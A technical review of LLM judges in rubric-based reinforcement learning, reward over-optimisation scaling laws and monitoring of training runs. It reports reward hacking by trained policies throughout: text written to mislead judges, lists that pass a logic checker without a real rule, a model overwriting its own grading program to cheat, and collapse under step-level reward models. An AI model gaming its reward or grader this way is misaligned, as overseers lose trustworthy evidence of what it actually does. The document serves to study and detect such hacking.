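Plesner and colleagues used twelve of the 52 judges they had screened to train Qwen3 policies with 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters. A HealthBench run had about 100 steps, each with 120 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt. Three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then graded the policies on 100 hard tasks and 40 easier ones. On 40 other tasks, the same three models supplied the reference verdicts for measuring each judge's accuracy and F1.

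The table gives averages over the three graders for hard and easier tasks combined. A dash means that there is no completed run.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 120B | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.43 | – | 0.28 |
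| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.46 | – | – |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.41 | – | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 4 Small | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.38 | – | 0.28 |
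| LFM2 24B | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The judge that agreed more with the graders did not produce the higher policy score. GPT oss 20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but the 8B policy scored 0.37 with GPT oss 20B as the judge and 0.46 with Grok. Grok's agreement figures are identical for the hard tasks and the combined set, so they may come from the hard tasks alone. On the hard tasks, the pattern is the same but weaker. GPT oss 20B's F1 was 0.78 and Grok's was 0.71, while the policy scored 0.28 with GPT oss 20B and 0.32 with Grok.

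A very weak judge seriously harmed the smaller policies. On the hard tasks, LFM2 24B had an F1 of 0.54, lower than the score of nearly 0.6 that a judge would get by accepting every criterion. Its precision and recall imply a Youden's J of only about 0.08. The 1.7B policy trained with it fell from 0.08 to 0.03 on these tasks, and its average response shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. The 8B policy still improved, from 0.16 to 0.21.

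Qwen3 8B failed as a judge even though its F1 on the hard tasks was 0.76, the same as Gemma 4 26B's. The 8B policy it trained, a copy of the same model, fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Self-judging does not fully explain this, because the 4B and 1.7B policies also got worse. Plesner and colleagues did not find the cause. Missing verdicts are one possible cause, since the judge gave no usable answer on 8.2% of criteria during screening. If verdicts were missing more often for long responses, training would have favoured short ones, and response length did grow little or slowly in these runs.

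The smaller policies seem to need a better judge. On the combined tasks, eleven of the twelve judges raised the 8B policy's score, but only three of eleven raised the 1.7B policy's. Even the best judge, Gemma 4 31B, may have made the 1.7B policy worse on easier tasks. The policy gained 0.18 on the hard tasks, which carry 38% of the weight in the combined score. That gain alone should have raised the combined score by 0.07, but it rose by only 0.04. If the untrained model's score uses the same weights, the policy lost about 0.05 on the easier tasks.

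### One cheap judge across three subjects

Plesner and colleagues also trained the 8B policy on finance and legal questions. In finance, training with six of the eight judges raised the policy's score from 0.23 to 0.45 or 0.46. Training with GPT oss 120B, which had an accuracy of 0.90, raised it to only 0.38, while training with Qwen3 Next 80B, which had an accuracy of 0.81, raised it to 0.45. The limit on response length may have contributed, because 96% of responses were cut off at the limit by the end of the run with GPT oss 120B. On legal questions, training with six of the seven judges raised the score from 0.30 to between 0.40 and 0.43, and training with GPT oss 120B raised it least, to 0.37.

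To compare ways of choosing a judge, they calculated the share of the available improvement that each choice captured:

share captured = (score with chosen judge − untrained score) / (best score with any judge − untrained score)

| Way of choosing | Share captured, 8B policy |
|---|---|
| Always Gemma 4 26B | 95% |
| Always Gemma 4 31B | 91% |
| Highest agreement (F1 × rank correlation) | 84% |
| Cheapest judge with accuracy of at least 0.80 | 82% |
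| Cheapest judge | 82% |
| Cheapest judge with F1 of at least 0.70 | 79% |

Choosing a judge by agreement worked only slightly better than choosing by price alone. Gemma 4 26B is a good first candidate, but 95% is probably optimistic for a new project, because Plesner and colleagues picked this judge after seeing the results. The averages cover 18 comparisons but reuse the same three training runs per judge, one for each subject. Without controlled repeats using different seeds, differences of a few points could be chance.

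Across the three policy sizes, with the Qwen3 8B judge excluded, judge accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in scores associated with the choice of judge. For the 8B policy alone, with that judge included, no single measure accounted for more than about 10%.

### Why accuracy predicts so little

GRPO trains the model on differences in reward between replies in the same group, and a rubric gives its criteria different weights. Accuracy and F1 don't account for the grouping or the weights. Suppose two judges grade four replies to the dental practice on whether they confirm the appointment (weight 5), answer the question about allergies (weight 3) and are polite (weight 2).

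| Reply | Criteria it meets | True reward | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Confirms, answers | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| B | Confirms, polite | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | Answers, polite | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | Polite | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

Judge 1 is wrong about the politeness of A and D, and judge 2 is wrong about whether A and D confirm the appointment. Each makes one false positive and one false negative in twelve verdicts, so both have an accuracy of 83% and an F1 of 0.86. Judge 1 still ranks the replies correctly and gives A an advantage of +1.24. Judge 2 gives A an advantage of −1.51 and D +0.90, so training makes A, the best reply, less likely and D, the worst, more likely.

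Some errors have no effect. If a judge credits all four replies with something none of them contains, it makes four mistakes but leaves the advantages unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch with their 20B judge. Ratings from 0 to 10 were less accurate than true/false verdicts in all four settings but produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons.

A judge's accuracy can also change as the policy learns. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B policy on medical questions with two different judges. On the untrained policy's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 82.9% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited. The share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training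 with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

### The 81% and 92% results

Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment from *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems with four judges that compared its answers with references. The two judges that were less accurate on the paper's benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B (61%) and Qwen3-1.7B (81%), pushed the policy below its starting point, while Qwen3-4B (92%) and GPT oss 20B (95%) improved it. These results suggest an accuracy threshold, but the experiment cannot locate one even for this policy, because no judge scored between 81% and 92%.

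The benchmark contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so J is twice the accuracy minus 1, which is 0.62 for the 81% judge and 0.84 for the 92% judge. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, random errors at J = 0.62 would slow learning but not reverse it. So the weaker judge's errors probably either were not random or were more frequent because the answers were harder to judge in training than in the benchmark. On a second test set, made up of answers that strong models had disagreed about, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was only 51.5% and Qwen3-4B's was 72.4%.

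Overall accuracy also covers answer types that a project may never use. Math-Verify scored 67% on the benchmark because it was barely better than guessing on multiple-choice and text answers. It scored 86% on numerical answers. Huang and colleagues raised a 7B policy's average maths accuracy by 14 points using Math-Verify as the only reward.

A judge with an accuracy of 80% can rank responses more reliably when the reward combines many criteria. Suppose the judge gets each verdict wrong 20% of the time, at random. With one verdict per response, it ranks a correct response above an incorrect one 64% of the time, ties them 32% of the time and reverses them 4% of the time. If one response instead meets eight of twelve equally weighted criteria and another meets four, the same judge ranks the better response higher 84% of the time, because some of its errors cancel out. This may be one reason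 why training on HealthBench with Gemma 4 26B as the judge produced good policies when the judge's accuracy was 78%.

The reference verdicts are uncertain too. Plesner and colleagues' three graders agreed on only 84% to 91% of criteria, so Gemma 4 31B, at 86%, was about as close to them as they were to one another. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared their judges with medical experts, on a different set of responses. GPT-OSS-120B scored a macro-F1 of 80.2, within the range of the panel members (79.7 to 80.9), and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. The gap between the two judges looks much smaller when they are compared with the experts than with the panel, although the two comparisons use different measures.

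### Judge errors and rubric errors

A judge makes an error when it misapplies a criterion, for example by accepting "15 March" as confirmation of an appointment on 14 March. The rubric itself can also be flawed. If it has no penalty for invented details, a judge that applies it perfectly will give full marks to a reply that includes an invented allergy.

Mahmoud and colleagues separated these problems by having the same frontier models compare responses with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the models chose the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but chose the untrained policy's response on 78.4% without it.

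| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, and only 9% covered errors or unwanted content. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second, down from 51.6%. Its responses also became 2.8 times as long. In the comparison without a rubric, the graders were instructed to score conciseness and to mark down long lists with several errors, which partly determines how strongly they preferred the untrained policy.

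A better judge reduced the loss of overall quality but did not eliminate it. In the medical runs, quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively. The remaining loss is a reason to change the rubric too, for example by adding criteria that penalise false claims and padding, although the researchers did not test such changes.

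The wording of the rubric can also cause judge errors. Of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, 36% had several parts, and the response met only some of them. In another 35%, the judge credited something the response only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted content that was related but not specific enough. The proportions were similar for both judges. Splitting a criterion such as "confirms the date and time" into two would probably prevent some of these errors, whichever judge a team uses.

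### Choosing a judge

A team should screen candidate judges on the policy's own responses, using several responses per prompt. For example, it could sample eight responses to each of 50 training prompts and have a frontier model grade them one criterion at a time, which costs about $53 at Claude Opus 4.6's HealthBench price. Each candidate then grades the same 400 responses with the grading prompt, batch size and retry rules planned for training. A person should check some of the verdicts on which a candidate and the frontier model disagree, since either could be wrong.

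Another useful measure, besides accuracy and J, is how often the candidate puts two responses from the same group in the same order as the reference. In the dental example, judge 1 orders all six pairs correctly, while judge 2 gets one right, ties one and reverses four. Plesner and colleagues did not test this measure, so a high score is a reason to try a judge but does not prove that it will train a good policy.

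The team can discard any candidate judge that has a J near 0, often fails to return a verdict or gives most groups identical rewards. A fixed minimum accuracy is harder to justify. No judge with an accuracy below 0.78 improved the 1.7B or 4B policy on the combined HealthBench tasks, but several judges below that level did on the hard tasks.

Two or three of the remaining judges should then each be tested in a short training run of the policy, with the same prompts and settings. A 50-step run at Plesner and colleagues' batch size produces 48,000 rollouts, which would cost about $22 to grade with Gemma 4 26B. Fifty steps would have been enough to expose the collapse with LFM2 24B, but other failures can take longer to appear. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the accuracy of a 0.5B policy trained with the weakest judge had fallen to 2% by step 150.

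An independent grader should score the trial policies and the untrained one on new prompts, because the training judge's scores can be misleading. In the same study, one judge's acceptance of answers to held-out problems rose from 57% to 91% with no detectable gain in accuracy. The measured gain also depends on how answers are sampled. After 50 steps, a 1.5B policy's accuracy had risen by 23 points with random sampling, but by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error, when it always chose the most likely next token. Most of the improvement came from giving its usual answer more consistently. For open-ended tasks, the grader should also compare some responses without the rubric, because scoring only with the rubric would miss anything the rubric leaves out.

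With 200 test problems, the standard error of each accuracy is about 3 percentage points, so a short trial can identify a bad judge but cannot reliably distinguish two good ones. If the scores are close, the team can choose the cheaper judge or repeat both trials with a new seed.

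## Over-optimisation: rising reward with falling quality

A judge that does well in a short trial can fail later in the run, because the policy keeps changing in whatever way raises its score. The failure doesn't show in the training reward, which keeps rising. The usual test is to have a more trusted grader score a sample of the policy's responses at each checkpoint, and to plot these scores, called the oracle reward, alongside the training reward.

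### Two curves that should rise together

The table shows an invented run on the dental emails. The training judge accepts 95% of correct responses throughout, but the policy gradually learns to write wrong responses that the judge also accepts.

| Stage | Correct responses (oracle reward) | Wrong responses the judge accepts | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 15% | 0.47 |
| Middle | 55% | 20% | 0.61 |
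| Late | 30% | 70% | 0.78 |

Accuracy and training reward both rise until the middle of the run, and the judge seems reliable. After that, accuracy falls by 25 points while the training reward rises faster than before, because the number of wrong responses the judge accepts grows by more than the number of correct responses falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports the same pattern in a real language model.

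Gupta and Joshi distinguish a plateau, in which the true reward stalls while the training reward rises, from a divergence, in which the true reward falls. A plateau wastes compute, but a divergence leaves the policy worse than at an earlier checkpoint.

### The over-optimisation law

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured both curves systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they treated the scores of a 6B-parameter reward model, trained on human rankings, as the true measure of quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained reward models with 3M to 3B parameters on up to 90,000 of the labels. Finally, they used PPO to train policies with 1.2B and 6B parameters, with the smaller reward models' scores as the reward and mostly without a penalty for drifting from the initial policy.

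Gao and colleagues plotted the rewards against the policy's distance from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of ln(p_now / p_start) over responses from the current policy

Here p_now and p_start are the probabilities that the current and starting policies give to the same response. Suppose the starting policy opens half its replies with "Dear" and half with "Hello", and the trained policy uses "Dear" 90% of the time. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. It would be 0 if nothing had changed. The divergence adds up over the tokens in a response, so a divergence of 20 over 300 tokens means each token is typically about 7% more likely than under the starting policy.

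With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The slope of the curve is α − β ln d − β. Setting this to zero gives the peak:

d_peak = exp(α/β − 1)

The gain at the peak is β × d_peak. The gain falls back to zero at 2.72 times the peak distance, where ln d = α/β. The next table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.4, and gives the gain in standard deviations of the oracle's scores.

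| d | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 (peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0 |

Stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late. For any values of α and β, the law gives 85% of the best gain at half the peak distance and only 61% at twice the peak distance. Without a drift penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run whose true reward peaked at step 400 would therefore return to its starting quality by about step 1,090.

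Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α stayed about the same. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 would raise the peak gain from 1.79 to 2.24 and double the KL divergence at which it occurs. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved results, but training four times on the same data did not.

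Policy size mattered less. The 6B policy started from a higher true reward and gained less than the 1.2B policy, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the two curves. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Penalising the policy for drifting from the starting model did not improve the true reward at any given distance from that model. The penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting model, much as stopping training early would, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

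They also used the law to predict the effect of retraining the reward model on new oracle labels during the run. Splitting the distance d into k equal rounds would add βd ln k to the gain. At d = 8 in the example, two rounds would add 2.2, more than the policy had lost since the peak. The prediction, which they did not test, assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

### Preference training and the amount of data

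Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also over-optimises, although it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Instead of the oracle reward, they used GPT-4's comparisons of the models' summaries with human-written ones.

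Quality rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting points. When the constraint on drift was loose, the 6.9B models often peaked after a quarter of the first pass through the data. The 2022 law fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the law, so the experiment does not show that the logarithmic form is better.

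Model size mattered more here than in the earlier experiments. Under the same settings, the 1B model drifted further, reached a lower peak and began to over-optimise almost at once, while the 6.9B model showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. This is probably because the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward model in these methods, so a smaller policy also means a smaller reward model. The smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation.

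Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

largest possible gain ≈ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula combines a limit from K with a limit from M. Picking the best of n random responses uses a divergence of roughly ln n and raises the true reward by about σ√(2 ln n), so a divergence of K limits the gain to about σ√(2K). The limit from M arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the data provide no reason to prefer any response outside that set.

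The second limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. With p = 1, going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the largest possible gain from 3.9σ to 4.9σ. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), further divergence cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. A larger dataset therefore justifies a slightly larger divergence, but nobody knows p for a real project, so the formula does not give a usable stopping point.

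The experiments support the slow growth better than the exact formula. Reward models with 0.6B to 4B parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70B model. The best true reward followed √(ln M) closely, but ln M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the 0.6B model with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than selection for the same gain, so the divergences in these experiments do not apply to a GRPO run.

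### A judge that improved in tests and failed in training

In the hybrid experiments on DeepScaleR, the 7B policy learned to exploit one judge. Huang and colleagues had made this judge by taking the 1.5B judge from their best hybrid and fine-tuning it on examples of good verification. The table gives four judges' precision and recall on answers that Math-Verify had rejected, then their average acceptance rate for six kinds of wrong answer written to mislead a judge.

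| Judge | Precision | Recall | Misleading answers accepted | Training reward against the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, no extra training | 0.68 | 0.49 | 18% | Close |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 22% | Separated near step 450 |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 14% | Close |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.4% | Within 0.004 |

Fine-tuning improved both standard measures. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions. Near step 450, the training reward jumped but GPT-4o's score did not. Towards the end of the run, both GPT-4o's score and the policy's benchmark accuracy collapsed. Most of the responses that exploited the judge contained no real answer.

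On DeepScaleR, the best checkpoint of the policy trained with this judge still slightly outscored the policy trained with the rule. On Skywork-OR1, the judge-trained policy reached only 55.5%, 3.2 points below the rule-trained policy, even though the judge had better recall than the rule.

xVerify-3B gives its verdict directly, without writing out any reasoning first. With it, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle for the whole run, and accuracy on AIME24 was still rising at the end, at 21.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can steer the reasoning a judge writes before its verdict, and that training only on right-or-wrong verdicts teaches a judge to ignore irrelevant text.

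xVerify-3B is also twice the size of the exploited judge and learned from different data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the direct verdict. Size is probably not the explanation, because a 0.5B version of xVerify accepted even fewer of the misleading answers.

The test with misleading answers identified the safest judge but did not predict which of the others would fail. The judge without extra training accepted 18% of the misleading answers, nearly as many as the exploited judge, but its run showed no hacking. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find this judge's flaws. The result could also be due to chance, since each judge had only one run on this dataset.

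### When the reference judge is fooled too

Direct verdicts did not protect against reward hacking on open-ended tasks. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge to score responses to general user requests from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7B to 14B parameters to reproduce these scores, some by giving only a score and others by reasoning first. They then trained three policies, with 4B, 7B and 8B parameters, on the Qwen3 judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps.

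All three policies ended in severe reward hacking with every size of score-only judge. Most reached the maximum training reward of 9 while the reference judge's scores fell. A larger judge delayed this fall and raised the peak before it, much as larger reward models did in 2022. A penalty on drift did not prevent the fall.

The results with reasoning judges were very different, as the next table shows. Agreement is given as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is 100 when agreement is perfect.

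| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Policy's score from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, score only, with the reference judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned only by reinforcement learning | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, about 40 tokens of copied reasoning | 79.9 | Severe hacking |
| 8B, about 980 tokens of copied reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
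| 4B, copied reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |

Agreement with the reference judge did not predict whether a judge would prevent reward hacking. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with it most, yet the policy trained with that judge still hacked its reward. The 4B reasoning judge agreed less, but its reward and the reference judge's score both rose. Only judges trained to imitate the reference judge's long reasoning produced this result. They needed a lot of compute, by default as many GPUs as the policy's training.

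The two rising curves were misleading. The reference judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. When Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from the 8B policy, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and was producing text that misled the judge. The reference judge kept giving these responses high scores even after several rewrites of its instructions, some of which directly targeted the misleading text.

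A grader that had played no part in the training also gave inflated scores. GPT-4.1 judged the policies on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, and the 8B policy won 89.6% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, enough to rank above Gemini 2.5. The 4B and 7B policies did not reach that level. A second language model is therefore not necessarily an independent check.

Gao and colleagues warned that their law might break down once policies could actively manipulate the reward model, but they considered their own models too weak to do so. In this experiment, an 8B policy was able to. Liu and colleagues correctly conclude that reasoning judges are more effective at raising the reference judge's score, but that score had stopped measuring quality. A judge that copies a stronger model's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so that an exploit that works on one also works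 on the other.

### Collapse under a step-level reward model

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, have produced some of the fastest failures in small policies. The table gives Agrawal and colleagues' results with a 7B process reward model. The gated versions use step scores only when the rule rejects every rollout in a group.

| Reward | 1.5B policy, GSM8K | 1.5B policy, MATH-500 | 7B policy, GSM8K | 7B policy, MATH-500 |
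|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 71.1% | 39.8% | 92.3% | 61.7% |
| Product of step scores | 31.2% | 14.2% | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Product of step scores, gated | 71.0% | 39.6% | – | – |
| *VeriGate* without the gate | 67.7% | 34.0% | – | – |
| *VeriGate* | 72.1% | 41.6% | 92.3% | 62.3% |

The survey by Gupta and Joshi describes the GSM8K result as a fall from 71.11 to 31.16, but these are the final scores of two separate policies, not the start and end of one run. The scores still differ by 40 points.

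The gate alone brought the 1.5B policy back to the rule's level. *VeriGate*'s separate advantages for each step recovered most of the loss even without the gate. With both, the policy finished above the rule by 1.0 point on GSM8K and 1.8 points on MATH-500. Each gain is about one standard error or less for a test of that size. Together they prevent the loss on these two benchmarks, but there is little evidence that the step scores add anything to the rule.

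Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the hacking with a plot that covers only hard prompts, on which the rule-based reward stayed close to zero for every method, including ordinary GRPO. The 40-point gap on GSM8K is much better evidence.

Simply adding the rule's reward to the step scores may not help. Singh and colleagues, whose main experiments used a 1.5B policy, trained with step scores from the same 7B process reward model. Final accuracy was 4.3%, 36.5 points below ordinary GRPO, and the policy almost never boxed its answer. When they added the rule's reward, accuracy was 4.0%. Once no rollout has a boxed answer, every rollout fails the rule, so only the step scores still guide the policy.

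The same process reward model did no harm when Singh and colleagues used it only as a baseline. It estimated how likely a partial solution was to succeed, and the training program subtracted this estimate from the rule's reward. The policy could not increase its reward by raising the step scores, and its accuracy was within 0.2 points of ordinary GRPO.

The same problem occurs with other process reward models. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained a 1.7B policy without reference answers in three runs, each using a different step-level model. In two runs, accuracy fell from about 53% to 2.2% and 0%. In the third, it rose to 55.2% by step 20 and then fell to 0% by about step 40.

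A less biased model of this kind reduces the damage but does not remove it. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that such a model raised a 1.5B policy's GSM8K score by 11.4 points, from 31.2% to 42.5%, still far below the 71.1% that Agrawal and colleagues reached with a rule. The starting scores match those of Agrawal and colleagues exactly on all six benchmarks, so they probably come from the same run and are not independent confirmation of the original collapse.

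Part of the weakness may be that these models reward how a solution is written. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which rephrasing a policy's solutions removed 43% of the reward it had gained from such a model.

### A rule that checked the wrong thing

A policy can exploit a rule-based reward even when every check is correct. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B policy on a logic task. The policy received descriptions of trains, some labelled eastbound and some westbound, and had to write a general rule such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tested whether the submitted rule labelled every train in the example correctly.

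A list of the individual trains and their labels passes this test without containing any general rule. For roughly the first 250 steps, the training reward matched the score from a stricter check. The two then diverged sharply as the policy submitted more lists. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points, on a scale with a maximum of 10. The stricter score had levelled off but had not fallen.

The stricter check renames the trains before testing the rule, so a general rule still works but a list of the old names does not. When Helff and colleagues trained a second copy of the policy with this check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero throughout training.

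An audit before training would probably have missed the flaw, because the two checks still agreed then. Whoever writes a check should therefore also consider the easiest response that would pass it. In this case, fixing the flaw took only one more run of the same program, without a judge.

### Are small policies safer?

A policy cannot exploit a flaw it never finds. Huang and colleagues give this as the reason the weaknesses of their 1.5B judge went unexploited. Similarly, in the controlled false-positive experiments, a trigger word did no harm to a model that never wrote it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the policy could overwrite its grading program, but only two of eight models learned to do so without seeing examples of cheating.

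Direct comparisons of policy sizes give little evidence that smaller policies over-optimise less. Gao and colleagues found no clear difference between 1.2B and 6B policies. The 1B model over-optimised soonest in the preference experiments, and the product of step scores severely degraded a 1.5B policy but barely affected a 7B one. Among finished models, Helff and colleagues found that GPT-5 Nano used the list shortcut in 184 of its answers to the 250 hardest logic tasks, while the full GPT-5 used it in only one. The 7B model OLMo-3 never used the shortcut, although it solved almost none of those tasks, so low ability alone does not produce it.

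A small policy may be more vulnerable partly because it earns few rewards for correct answers, so training has little to reinforce other than wrong answers that the judge accepts. Gupta and Joshi report that policies able to alter their own grader returned to cheating most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce. In one such case, Phi-4-mini, a 3.8B model, cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the programming problems.

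Small policies also tend to get weak judges, because teams training a 1B model rarely want to pay for a 70B grader. Even a tiny policy can find a flaw in a weak judge, as in the run that left a 0.5B policy with 2% accuracy. Larger judges and reward models delayed the decline in quality in both Liu's and Gao's studies, so the judge's strength relative to the policy is probably a better guide to the risk of over-optimisation than the policy's size alone.

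A single run without over-optimisation is weak evidence that a setup is safe. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a judge that marked answers right or wrong, in which five of ten runs on MATH collapsed although the runs differed only in their random seed. In another experiment, researchers built eight biases into judges, and policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps, so a 50-step trial would have missed all six.

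## Monitoring a run and correcting it

Over-optimisation can begin hundreds of steps into a run, so a trusted grader needs to keep checking the policy's responses throughout training. More detailed logs cannot replace these checks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no one can tell from the training record alone whether a verifier accepts wrong answers. If a judge accepts 1,000 responses, the policy gets the same rewards and updates whether all 1,000 are correct or only 500 are, so every logged number is the same. In the paper's experiment with a 0.5B policy, GRPO raised the share of accepted responses to 99.4%, but only 2.2% were correct.

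### A routine check

1. Before training and every 25 steps after that, draw 200 recent rollouts at random, one per prompt.
2. Have a stronger model grade them without seeing the training verdicts. It should not be the model that supplies the reward, and it should have the reference answers if there are any.
3. Plot the share it marks correct (the oracle reward) beside the training reward for the same rollouts.
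4. Recalculate the training verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates.
5. Have a person read the ten highest-scoring rollouts and some of those on which the graders disagree, because a policy can learn to fool both graders.

Grading with an exact checker takes almost no compute. Egashira and colleagues calculated error rates from all 256 rollouts in every step. They also used each prompt only once, so the policy could not improve the error rates by memorising answers.

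The next table shows the results of one check on the invented dental-email judge, which accepts 95% of correct responses and 15% of wrong ones.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle reward | 80/200 = 40% | 33% to 47% |
| False-positive rate | 18/120 = 15% | 10% to 22% |
| False-negative rate | 4/80 = 5% | 2% to 12% |
| Training reward minus oracle reward | 14/200 = 7 points | 2.5 to 11.5 points |

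The estimate of the gap between the two rewards is more precise than that of the oracle reward, because both graders scored the same responses. Comparing two separate samples of 200 would roughly double the error in the gap. Changes over time are harder to detect. With 200 rollouts per check, the oracle reward has to move by about 10 points between checks before the change is clear, and detecting a 5-point change takes about 750 rollouts per check. Drawing the 200 rollouts as 25 groups of eight, instead of one per prompt, would lose much of this precision. With the error correlation Xin found, they would be worth only about 42 independent rollouts.

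At the prices given earlier for Claude Opus 4.6, comparing 200 answers with references costs about $2.30. A 300-step run needs 13 of these checks, which cost $30 in total. Grading 200 responses against a HealthBench rubric costs about $27, and 13 such checks cost $346. That is more than twice the $138 cost of grading the entire run with Gemma 4 26B. Checking every 50 steps would reduce the $346 to $186.

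A language model can also read rollouts and flag suspicious ones without reference answers. *RH-Detect* (2026) tested this on data from eleven public datasets. On open-ended tasks, the models' AUROC (the chance that a detector gives a hacked response a higher suspicion score than an honest one) ranged from 0.817 to 0.962. The four best models were less accurate on two sources, MALT and TRACE, and the paper identifies tool use over several turns as the main weakness. Such a detector is useful for choosing which rollouts a person should read, but false alarms make it a poor measure of how common hacking is. If 20 of 1,000 rollouts are hacks and a detector flags 90% of the hacks and 10% of the honest rollouts, only 18 of the 116 rollouts it flags are hacks.

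### What each pattern suggests

| Pattern | Likely cause | Inspect first |
|---|---|---|
| Training and oracle rewards both flat | No correct rollouts to learn from, or a software fault | The share of groups with mixed rewards |
| Training reward rises alone | The policy triggers false positives | Newly accepted wrong responses, for a shared phrase or format |
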